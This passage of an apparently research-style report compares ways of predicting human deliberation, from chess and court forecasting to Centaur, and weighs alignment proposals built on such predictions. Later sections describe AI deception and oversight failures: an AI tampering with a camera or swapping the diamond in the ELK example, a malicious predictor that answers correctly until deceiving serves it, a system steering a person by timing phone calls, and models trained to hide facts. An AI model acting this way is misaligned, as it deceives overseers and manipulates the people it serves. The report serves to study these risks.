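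Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast with a chess model, Allie, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie learned from 91 million fast games to predict which moves people would make, when they would resign, and how long they would think. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. One version searched longer in positions where it expected a person to think longer. Allie learned to evaluate positions only from human games, so its search is closer to simulating a player than a search using Stockfish's evaluations would be.

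On 884,049 positions, Allie predicted 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with it. Search improved the predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher. But when Allie played games on Lichess against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Part of the weakness without search came from picking moves at random according to their probabilities, which occasionally produces a blunder. But a version that always played the move a 2500-rated player was most likely to make still performed at only 2260.

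A model can be right about nearly as many individual steps as a better model and still reach the wrong result, because a few missed steps decide the game. If Allie without search played out a strong player's game, it would often lose from a position the real person would have won. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to how well a simulation would predict the end of a long deliberation. Playing out games from the middle and comparing the results with the real ones would be more informative.

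### Better imitation or more calculation

A model can also predict better without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and can adjust which squares it relates to each other. Their model, Maia-3, correctly predicted 57.1% of moves on the positions Zhang and colleagues had used. It used no search and had less than a quarter as many adjustable numbers as Allie. It beat Allie with search by 1.2 percentage points, six times the gain that search had given Allie. Maia-3 also learned from more recent games, so the design may not account for all of the improvement.

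Predicting some players seems to require more than imitation. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) kept a version of Maia-3 fixed and used it to list the 16 moves a person would most probably play. Stockfish evaluated those moves, and a small network learned to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, who are among the best on Lichess, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the improvement was tiny.

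To check whether the extra training had caused the gain, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most when the player had avoided a tactically flawed move that Maia-3 ranked first, which is when one would expect calculation to matter.

Another possible explanation is that some players cheat by copying an engine's moves, which Stockfish would help to predict. Bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules had made between 76% and 98% of the moves in the original data for the highest ratings. Carlson removed them, which left only 105 players in the test at that level, but some cheats may have escaped detection. A parallel experiment in Go makes it unlikely that cheating explains the whole effect. Search improved predictions of professionals' moves from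 2014 and 2015, before they had superhuman programs to learn from, by about as much as it did for professionals' moves from 2025, but it didn't improve predictions of amateurs' moves.

Even so, *Matilda* is only weak evidence for simulation, because Stockfish doesn't search the way a person does. Its evaluations help with prediction because they identify good moves, which strong players usually find. In the 2018 study of slow judgments, knowing the correct answer helped to predict people's verdicts on political claims for much the same reason, and this didn't require reproducing anyone's reasoning. The experiments by Jacob and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant because the values in their searches came from models of human play. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points in those experiments.

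*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a much larger improvement, 25% over Maia. The paper contrasts its method with Maia, which has no explicit model of a player's thinking. If the result held up against Maia-3, it would be the best evidence in chess for modelling the thinking. For now, it deserves less weight than the comparisons that add search to an otherwise identical model.

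### How predictable a chess player is

An accuracy of 57% may be closer to the limit than it sounds. If 60% of players at a given level would capture the pawn in some position and the rest would retreat the knight, a predictor that knows only the player's level can't be right more than 60% of the time there. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual score for ignoring this variability, since it counts only whether the model's first choice matched the player's move. A better score would reward a model for giving the capture a probability of 60% instead of 95%.

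Existing games don't show where the noise ceiling is, because most positions after the opening occur only once. So it is hard to tell whether a two-point gain closes a tenth of the remaining gap or most of it.

Knowing who is playing raises the limit a little. Carlson cites earlier work in which retraining Maia on one person's games improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but this took at least 5,000 games. With 1,000 games, retraining often made the predictions worse. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces the data needed by first teaching a model how individuals differ. According to Carlson, that method needs about 20 games.

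### The US Supreme Court

Court cases involve much longer deliberation than chess moves. The justices of the US Supreme Court read written arguments, hear lawyers, confer and exchange drafts over several months. The result is usually simple to score because the Court either upholds or reverses the lower court's decision.

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn compared a statistical model's forecasts of the Court's decisions with those of a panel of legal experts. They published both sets of forecasts before the Court decided the cases of the term that began in October 2002. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as the lower court it came from, the area of law, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It predicted each justice's vote using a short series of questions about these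 facts, which the researchers had derived from the justices' earlier votes. It had no information about the legal arguments. The experts could read the documents and use any method they liked.

The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59%. The two were almost equal on the votes of individual justices, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The model did better on outcomes mainly because it was better at predicting the justices in the middle, whose votes often decided the case.

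In this well-known result, direct prediction beat experts who presumably tried to think each case through. But the Court reverses most of the cases it agrees to hear, so always predicting "reverse" would also have done well. The experts' poor result shows that understanding the arguments didn't help them enough to make up for ignoring how often the Court reverses. It doesn't show that a good simulation of the justices would fail. We also don't know how many of the experts tried to imagine the justices' reasoning and how many relied on a general impression of their politics.

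A later statistical model by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) covered far more cases. It correctly predicted about 70% of the Court's outcomes over two centuries, using only information available before each decision. It also worked from facts about the case and the justices' records.

Sil Hamilton's *Blind Judgement* (2023) simulated the Court more directly. Hamilton trained nine language models, each on the opinions written by one justice, and had them vote on 96 real cases. They did better than chance but worse than the statistical models. The training material may partly explain this, since justices write their opinions to defend a vote they have already decided on.

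Current language models contain far more legal information than those nine did, but testing them on old cases is risky because their training data may include the decisions. If it does, a correct prediction shows only that the model memorized the outcome. A fair test has to use cases the Court decided after the model's training data ended. The Court's decisions also provide no noise ceiling, because the same nine justices never decide the same case twice from scratch.

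### Cognitive models and flexible predictors

When a cognitive model predicts the wrong choice, the model may be missing something, or the person may have picked at random. Psychologists can repeat their experiments with thousands of people, which makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed a way to tell the difference in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020). They first train a flexible network on a very large set of choices. With enough data, the network learns nearly everything about the choices that can be predicted from the question, so its accuracy roughly matches the noise ceiling. They then compare the cognitive model with the network instead of with the raw choices. Where the network makes a confident prediction and the cognitive model's prediction differs, the cognitive model is probably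 missing something. The researchers work out what it is, add it, and compare again.

They tried this on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. A simple model might give each potential victim a value and predict that people will save the group with the higher total. Using the network, they found choices that no such sum could explain. For example, people were harsher towards adults who crossed against the light than towards children who did the same, and they treated criminals almost as if they weren't human. The researchers confirmed these effects in new experiments, and adding them to the model improved its predictions.

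In this case, the flexible predictor initially predicted people better than the explicit account of their thinking did, and researchers used the predictor to improve the account. This method would be hard to use to build a cognitive model of long deliberation because it needs a huge number of answers. The Moral Machine collected about 40 million quick ones.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues took the flexible approach much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary English. They then trained a version of the language model Llama with 70 billion adjustable numbers to predict each participant's next choice, and called the result Centaur.

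The group tested Centaur on participants who weren't in its training data and compared it with cognitive models psychologists had developed for particular experiments. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of 64% (e^−0.44), and the cognitive models gave it 57%. Centaur also still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as replacing a cover story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

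Centaur takes the instructions and a participant's earlier choices and gives probabilities for the next choice, without first writing out the participant's thoughts. By the definitions used here, it is a direct predictor, though its output can be fed back to it to simulate a participant going through a whole experiment. Its success is strong evidence that a predictor can do better than existing accounts of people's mental steps without using an explicit account of those steps.

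Binz and colleagues also presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and many psychologists objected. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues pointed out that people can hold about seven digits in short-term memory, while Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Centaur's answers may match people's in the experiments it learned from, but it evidently lacks the memory limit that shapes people's answers in many other experiments.

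Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur was using the instructions. They removed the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to always choose the same letter. In several cases, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well. A person given the new order would have obeyed it, so Centaur must have been relying partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

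Centaur still leads on the original experiments despite these objections, which matter more for predicting people under new conditions. If someone reminded Dana to check her units, a predictor that didn't factor in the reminder would still predict her usual answer.

The two approaches can also help each other. In the same paper, Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between products using experts' ratings. They had a reasoning model propose a strategy in words, then used Centaur to find choices that the strategy should have predicted but didn't. After a revision, a simple cognitive model that combined two explicit rules of thumb predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and anyone could see how it worked.

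### When written reasoning makes people look too sensible

Language models allow another clean comparison, because the same model can predict a person's answer immediately or after writing out reasoning. Which method predicts better depends on whose reasoning the model produces.

In an experiment from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 on average, but four out of five people chose the certain 3,000. A model that calculates the average correctly and concludes that people will gamble would be wrong about most of them.

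Ryan Liu and colleagues found this pattern in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024). They asked several leading models to predict people's choices in a large collection of gambles. When the models reasoned in writing first, their predictions followed the average payoffs more closely than people's choices did. In a second set of tests, the models inferred what someone wanted from their choices. These inferences agreed well with those of human judges, because people also assume that others act more rationally than they really do. A model could easily have picked up this assumption from what people write about each other.

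*SimBench* (2025), by Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, tested predictions over a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets on how groups of people responded to tasks ranging from moral dilemmas to economic games. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Larger models did better, but letting a model compute for longer before answering did not help. Training that makes models better assistants improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people differ.

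Written reasoning may still help. The models in these tests were trained to reason towards correct or helpful answers. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model when its reasoning led to an accurate prediction of people's choices between gambles. The trained model predicted the choices well, and its reasoning attributed them to things people care about, such as avoiding losses. But this is an analyst's account of why people choose as they do, and it may not resemble what anyone thinks in the few seconds they spend on the question.

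Facts about a person can help more than extra reasoning. In an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, language models received the transcript of a long interview with each of about a thousand people, then answered survey questions as that person would. The participants also answered the questions twice, two weeks apart, which gave the researchers a noise ceiling. *Amadeus* (2026) reports that agents with both interview and survey data reached 86% of the participants' own consistency. If a participant repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks, such an agent would get about 69% right (0.86 × 0.80). However, the surveys covered opinions that people could state immediately, and the researchers didn't ask participants to deliberate between them.

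### What happens after hours of discussion

Most of these comparisons concern judgments that take seconds. People made the chess moves in well under a minute on average, and most of the choices in Centaur's experiments were also quick. The court forecasts concern months of deliberation, and the experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand concerned research lasting about 45 minutes per claim, but neither included a test of a simulation and a direct predictor on the same judgments that would show which steps helped. The best evidence on reproducing human thinking therefore comes from tasks that involve little deliberation.

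Group discussions are useful for studying longer deliberation because organisers often record what people think before and after. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that when a jury's first vote produced a majority, the jury ended up on that side in roughly nine cases out of ten. A direct predictor that counted the first votes and ignored the discussion would therefore have been right about 90% of the time in those cases. To do better, a simulation of the discussion would have to identify the remaining tenth, in which a minority persuaded everyone else, without wrongly predicting reversals in the other cases.

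The first vote already reflects some deliberation, because jurors have sat through a trial. Jurors usually have to agree on a verdict, so some may give in without changing their minds. Predicting the verdict is easier than predicting what each juror would privately conclude.

Opinions can move much further when people discuss something they haven't studied before. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts. The share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to leave the country before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Predicting that people would keep their first opinion would have overstated Republican support for that policy by 39 percentage points.

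A direct predictor could learn from earlier events of this kind that strong partisan positions tend to soften. A simulation would have language models argue with each other as the participants, and might show which arguments softened those positions. Research on simulated discussion gives some reason for caution. Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues (2023) had language models play people with different opinions on factual questions, and the group tended to drift towards the scientifically correct answer even when its members were supposed to be sceptics. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models assigned to argue for a political party drifted towards the model's own leanings.

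That drift could make a simulation look more accurate than it is if real participants also become better informed and more moderate, but for different reasons. To check for this, researchers would need to test the simulation on topics where discussion made people more extreme or made their beliefs less accurate. They would also need to score each participant separately, since a simulation can get the average right while being wrong about which people changed their views.

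Events like America in One Room already provide much of the data needed for such a comparison, including answers from a control group that was surveyed twice but didn't take part in the discussions. Those answers show how much opinions change anyway over the same period. Researchers could have one model predict participants' final answers directly from their first answers and background, and have a second model simulate the discussions from the same information before making its predictions. If the second model was more accurate for people whose opinions had changed, that would be evidence that simulating the discussions helped.

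## What each method gets wrong, and what the errors cost

In most of the experiments on predicting people, a wrong prediction did no harm because nobody acted on it. The alignment proposals would have an AI system act on its predictions, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. A system that wrongly predicts Dana would prefer the third floor to the fourth does her little harm, but one that is wrong about why she wants to move at all may sell her flat for no good reason.

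### A good plan for the wrong goal

Jessica Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be, because one efficient way to predict someone's plan is to work out what they want and then plan towards it. She worried that such a system could plan well but misjudge what the person wants.

Suppose that before Dana bought her flat, she rented several others. Each was the cheapest on offer and also the closest to her friends, who live in the cheap part of town. A predictor that assumes she wants low costs will get all these choices right, and so will one that assumes she wants to be near her friends. If the first assumption is wrong, a predictor that relies on it to work out what Dana would decide after two weeks of thought about moving may produce an excellent plan for living cheaply in a town where she knows nobody. A predictor that made the same mistake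 but planned less well might only have suggested a cheaper flat down the road.

More data would help if it included decisions on which the two explanations disagree. If they disagree on 1% of Dana's decisions, the chance that n recorded decisions include no such case is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 decisions and 0.7% for 500. Collecting 500 quick ratings takes an afternoon, but 500 two-week deliberations take about 20 years. The rate of disagreement may also be higher for the decisions the system will face. A system that searches for ways to cut Dana's costs will find many that take her away from her friends, so the explanations will disagree far more often about its plans than about her past decisions.

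Taylor thought an important advantage of basing an AI's goals on short-term predictions of people was that researchers could test the predictions. To tell good predictors from bad ones, they can compare the forecasts with what people do. They can't do the same for a system's idea of what someone ultimately values. This advantage shrinks as the deliberation gets longer.

Taylor and others also discussed whether data would correct a predictor that relies on a mistaken theory of rational choice. An optimistic participant expected that it would, because for any predictor with this fault there should be a similar one that lacks it and predicts better, and a few examples that distinguish the two would be enough. A more cautious participant pointed out that the better predictor has to be among the candidates. If predictors can differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, covering every combination takes about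 a million predictors (2^20), even though there are only 20 separate corrections to learn. This participant therefore preferred a system that corrects any predictable bias in its forecasts, even if no single candidate is free of every bias. Such a system might learn that its forecasts give too much weight to rent without having a complete model of Dana.

The optimist thought a mistaken theory of choice was a mild problem, and that a designer who couldn't cope with it would have no hope against a malicious predictor. Taylor had given an extreme example of a malicious predictor, one that contains an agent with its own goals. The agent predicts correctly until a wrong prediction would serve those goals. More data on ordinary questions can't expose it, because it answers them correctly.

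Goldberg's formulas don't have this problem because they contain no planner. Their mistakes are ordinary ones, such as a rating that is a point too high. The danger is in direct predictors powerful enough to handle long deliberation. A step model could also misread Dana's aim, but it writes out her supposed thoughts, so anyone who knows her might notice that none of them are about her friends.

Taylor saw supervising the intermediate steps as a way to keep a system's planning similar to planning that people understand. Amplification allows this supervision while people are still splitting up the questions. But the distilled model answers in one pass and may plan in a way nobody has checked.

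A system that acts on probabilities is safer as long as it doesn't give either explanation too low a probability. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that Dana mainly wants low costs and a 10% chance that she mainly wants to be near her friends. It scores the move to the cheap town at +1 in the first case and −20 in the second. The expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the system doesn't move her. If it assigns only a 1% chance to the second case, the expected score is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, and the system moves her.

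### Answers that copy human mistakes

An accurate prediction of what a person would believe can also do harm if that belief would be wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video then looks perfect, although the part of the AI that predicted it must have information about the trick. Researchers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

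This training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People are right about the training situations, so both give the same answers and get the same score. But once the AI finds a trick that no viewer could detect, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily produce a human simulator, but they look for methods that work in the worst case, and this training method doesn't rule one out.

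Mistakes in the training answers make training more likely to produce a human simulator, because a human simulator reproduces the mistakes, while a direct translator is penalised for answering those questions correctly. If 0.1% of a million answers are wrong, 1,000 examples favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the few examples that most influence the reporter, then checking them more carefully or discarding them.

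One forum commenter suggested a cruder safeguard as an illustration. Researchers would divide the data into 30 parts, train a model on every possible set of ten parts, and reject any plan that even one model flagged. With up to 20 wrong answers in the data, at least one model would be trained only on correct ones. But the scheme needs about 30 million models and would probably reject many good plans.

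A human simulator of Dana would answer 0.95 to the Moscow question. That is ideal for predicting what she will say, but it fails to give her answer under better conditions. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because Dana could study a doctored video for a week and become even more certain that the diamond was safe.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example of a language model that outputs whatever answer the questioner is most likely to believe. It outputs "yes" when asked whether it is now completely honest, and a request for an important insight produces the claim that all problems are the fault of people the questioner already dislikes.

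Christiano and colleagues find a gap between what an AI knows and what people can learn, even when they assume for the sake of argument that amplification and debate, which are supposed to help people understand more, work as well as anyone could hope. The AI acquired its knowledge through training that adjusts a network's numbers automatically. People, even with AI assistants, learn through explanations and experiments that they can follow, which may take far more computing. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The AI guarding the diamond might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody has had time to learn. A human simulator would then report what the best-informed person would believe, which would still be wrong.

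Other proposals try to favor the direct translator on some measure besides accuracy. One would reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses entries to a contest on the problem, a human simulator could earn this reward without giving more informative answers. It could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible.

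*elk contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the predictor pass its understanding through human concepts before it produces the video. A human simulator would lose information that the predictor needs, so its videos would be less accurate. But if human concepts aren't detailed enough for good predictions, developers would have to accept a less accurate predictor.

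Experiments give some reason to hope that a language model trained on flawed answers won't simply copy the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from much weaker ones, and the strong models usually did better than the weaker ones. But the researchers warned that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing might copy human mistakes more easily than a weak model's.

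*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, trains models without human answers. The method searches for a consistent set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another. On several standard tasks, models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct answers, and better than models trained on crowdworkers' answers. However, a human simulator's answers could be consistent too. The method also can't discover a preference that isn't already prominent in the model, such as a private liking for poems about the sun, so it is a poor way to find out what Dana in particular wants.

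In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to recover the fact was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue. The researchers could check the results because they had planted the facts themselves, but nobody could do the same for a trick that no person can detect.

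All four approaches can copy human mistakes. A faithful simulation copies them by design. Direct predictors average out a person's random mistakes, as Goldberg's formulas did, but learn the consistent ones. Amplification removes mistakes that a helper would catch but keeps those that every copy of Dana would make. If a system that acts under uncertainty bases its probabilities on people's ratings, their mistakes will affect those probabilities. The 2012 proposal at least makes correct answers the goal, because the imagined person can find out what the AI really did.

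### Deliberation with more than one possible end

So far, this report has treated the person's considered conclusion as a single answer that a method gets right or wrong. Vanessa Kosoy made the same assumption in a 2016 example about aliens who consider "rubes" sacred and "bleggs" abhorrent. They agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but disagree about blue cubes. Kosoy supposed that with enough time the aliens would conclude that blue cubes are rubes, so an AI that could predict this should treat blue cubes as sacred.

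But the aliens might decide that blue cubes are rubes if they discuss shape first and bleggs if they discuss colour first. In the same exchange, Christiano said that people have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, and that these could develop differently depending on the path their reflection took. His proposal lets reflection continue until it has probably settled down, but it gives no way to choose between two groups of aliens who have settled on opposite answers.

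The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the underlying idea in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He calls it idealizing subjectivism, the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. It is close to his own best guess, but he finds three problems with it:

- Circularity: people need some values to decide which changes would make them an improved version of themselves.
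- Indeterminacy: different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different values.
- Passivity: the view treats values as something to discover, when people also have to create them.

Carlsmith concludes that idealization probably can't provide the single authoritative standard some people hope for. People can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give the results of different kinds of reflection. If he is right, predicting what Dana would conclude after a particular kind of deliberation doesn't settle what to do until someone decides how much that conclusion should count.

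Experiments confirm that the order in which people consider cases can affect their judgments, even if they are experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers versions of well-known moral puzzles in different orders, and the order affected their judgments as much as it affected those of other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. The wait was short, though, so weeks of thought might still reduce it.

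Social influence can also lead similar groups to different choices. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which thousands of people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. They divided the listeners into groups and showed each person how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. Choosing a song involves little deliberation, but people who spend years discussing values also hear what others think.

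### Two phone calls

Suppose Dana is considering moving and will get two phone calls. A former colleague will describe a wonderful job, and her sister will ask who she would call in an emergency. The first call affects how she hears the second. There is a 0.6 probability that the colleague calls first, in which case Dana spends a month thinking and ends up 90% in favour of moving. If her sister calls first, she ends up 10% in favour. Either way, she has heard both sides and stands by her conclusion.

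A single run of a perfect simulation gives 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which call it samples. Many runs would reveal the split, but someone who looked at only one would not know it existed.

A direct predictor can give the same split as a distribution. If its developers train it to output a single number with the smallest squared error, it gives the average,

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Dana never reaches this conclusion, whoever calls first.

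Amplification leaves out the phone calls. The Dana at the top of the tree reads short replies about the job and her friendships, and answers, say, 0.7. That answer comes from a different process, and neither of her real deliberations would have produced it. Whether it has more authority than the answers they would have produced is the kind of question Carlsmith thinks people have to decide for themselves.

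At these odds, selling the flat is still worth 0.2. Renting it out for a year while Dana tries out the new city might be worth 0.5 whatever she would conclude, so a system that acts on probabilities chooses that compromise. The choice is sensible, though Dana would consider it second best whichever conclusion she reached.

The probability of 0.6 is now the chance that the colleague calls first, which the system may be able to change. Earlier, it was the system's uncertainty about a fixed verdict. By arranging for the colleague to call first, the system could make Dana's approval certain and raise the value of selling from 0.2 to 1. That would be manipulating her, even though the system's probabilities would all be accurate.

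Christiano's hourly checks for lost value would be effective against a system that threatened or drugged Dana. But she might not object to the timing of a phone call, or even notice it. Somebody's call has to come first, and friends and advertisers often try to influence what people hear first.

### Can wiser people fix the process from inside?

A sealed, imaginary deliberation can still go wrong, even though it keeps the AI out. A forum commenter, probably the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, warned that social pressure could turn nasty, or that an ideal environment could twist people in ways nobody can predict yet. The people deliberating could also fall for a "siren world", one that looks irresistible to anyone judging it but is terrible underneath. The commenter argued that because we already know how indirect normativity could fail, we can't use it as a definition of human values.

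Someone replied that the people inside the deliberation can think about these failures too. They could isolate part of their group, watch how it develops, and correct the process if it goes wrong. They can then prevent any failure they can anticipate.

The commenter called this an almost fully general answer, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. Those versions might miss a particular danger, or notice it only after they had changed too much to care. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone noticed, but it would also give social pressure more chances to do harm. The commenter therefore wanted as many people as possible to look for flaws before anyone built such a system.

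Another participant took a middle position, that the people deliberating would need to start with some critical set of considerations and could probably work out the rest. On that view, designers have to decide which warnings to give people at the start, but they don't need a complete theory of human values. The warnings they choose may influence what people conclude.

### Simulated people who might suffer

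To estimate how often Dana would reach each conclusion, someone might run a simulation 10,000 times. If each run covers a week of thought, the runs contain about 192 years of thinking. After each run, the program deletes Dana's thoughts and starts again. This only uses electricity if the simulation is just a calculation, but if each run is a person, 10,000 people live through a week of thought, some of it unhappy, and then die.

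Nick Bostrom calls this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A powerful AI might create detailed simulations of people to learn about human psychology, expose them to various conditions and then discard them. The harm would happen inside the computer, so people watching only what the AI does in the outside world could miss it.

Whether a simulation can suffer is disputed. Many philosophers think that anything that works the way a brain does would have experiences, whatever it is made of. Others, including supporters of integrated information theory, hold that an ordinary digital computer couldn't be conscious even if it simulated a brain perfectly. The possibility of suffering still counts against simulation, because even with only a 1% chance that the runs are conscious, the expected amount of experience in 10,000 of them is nearly two years.

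Designers could make the simulated people comfortable, but this would make the prediction less accurate. Thinking about leaving her friends makes Dana miserable, and a simulation that spares her this may reach a different conclusion. Designers could also store finished runs instead of deleting them, or ask the real Dana for permission, though it is doubtful that she can consent for a copy who may feel differently.

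Taylor's colleague Nate Soares warned that if a predictor simulates people in enough detail, they might try to break out of the system. Kosoy suggested running such computations in encrypted form, so that only their output could affect anything outside. Encryption might protect the outside world, but it wouldn't help anyone suffering inside, and it could make the suffering harder to detect.

Less detailed methods avoid much of the problem. Nobody thinks that Goldberg's formulas, with 11 weights each, or the diffusion model, which follows a single running total, have feelings. A large network that imitates Dana's thoughts one by one is a harder case, because it reproduces what she would write down but may work nothing like her brain.

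The least worrying methods may be unable to predict the hardest deliberations. If Taylor is right that predicting two weeks of original thought takes planning as good as the thinker's, an accurate direct predictor has to do a lot of thinking too. It could think differently from Dana, and so might not feel what she feels. But nobody knows which features of a computation matter for suffering, so we can't be sure that a predictor is harmless just because it takes different steps.

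In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should test each computation before running it, using what he called a nonperson predicate. The test may fail to clear many harmless computations, but it must never clear one that is a person. Goldberg's formulas would pass easily. Nobody has a test that could clear a detailed model of someone's thinking, so under this rule an AI could not run such a model.

Amplification doesn't raise this problem when the questions are answered by real people, whose lives continue afterwards. If emulated copies of Dana answered them instead, a tree of 11,111 people would require creating 11,111 copies that each live for an hour. Replacing the copies with a trained model would avoid creating them again for every question, but wouldn't undo the harm of producing the training examples.

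A system that acts under uncertainty doesn't need to run the deliberation, which is an advantage when the deliberation lasts for centuries. But the system may still run parts of the deliberation to improve its estimates, and has a reason to whenever better estimates are worth more than the computing they take. Unless its goal also counts the welfare of simulated people, it will ignore any harm this does to them. Kosoy acknowledged that her own alternative, which would train an algorithm on large numbers of artificial agents, was very prone to mind crime, and she doubted that Christiano's was immune.

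The table shows how each problem affects the four methods.

| Problem | Simulation | Direct prediction | Amplification | Acting under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planning, wrong goal | Possible, but people can read a step model's thoughts | Most exposed if the predictor is a strong planner | People can check the steps until distillation replaces them | Limited while the right goal keeps enough probability |
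| Copied human mistakes | Copies them by design | Averages out random slips and learns consistent errors | Removes mistakes that helpers catch and keeps shared ones | Depends on the evidence behind the probabilities |
| More than one possible conclusion | One run shows one path; many runs show the split | Gives the split, or an average the person would never reach | Gives the verdict of a different process | Compromises, but may gain by steering the person |
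| Suffering of simulated people | Serious for brain emulations, unclear for step models | Negligible for simple formulas, unclear for powerful predictors | None with real helpers, serious with emulated ones | Arises if the system runs simulations to improve its estimates |
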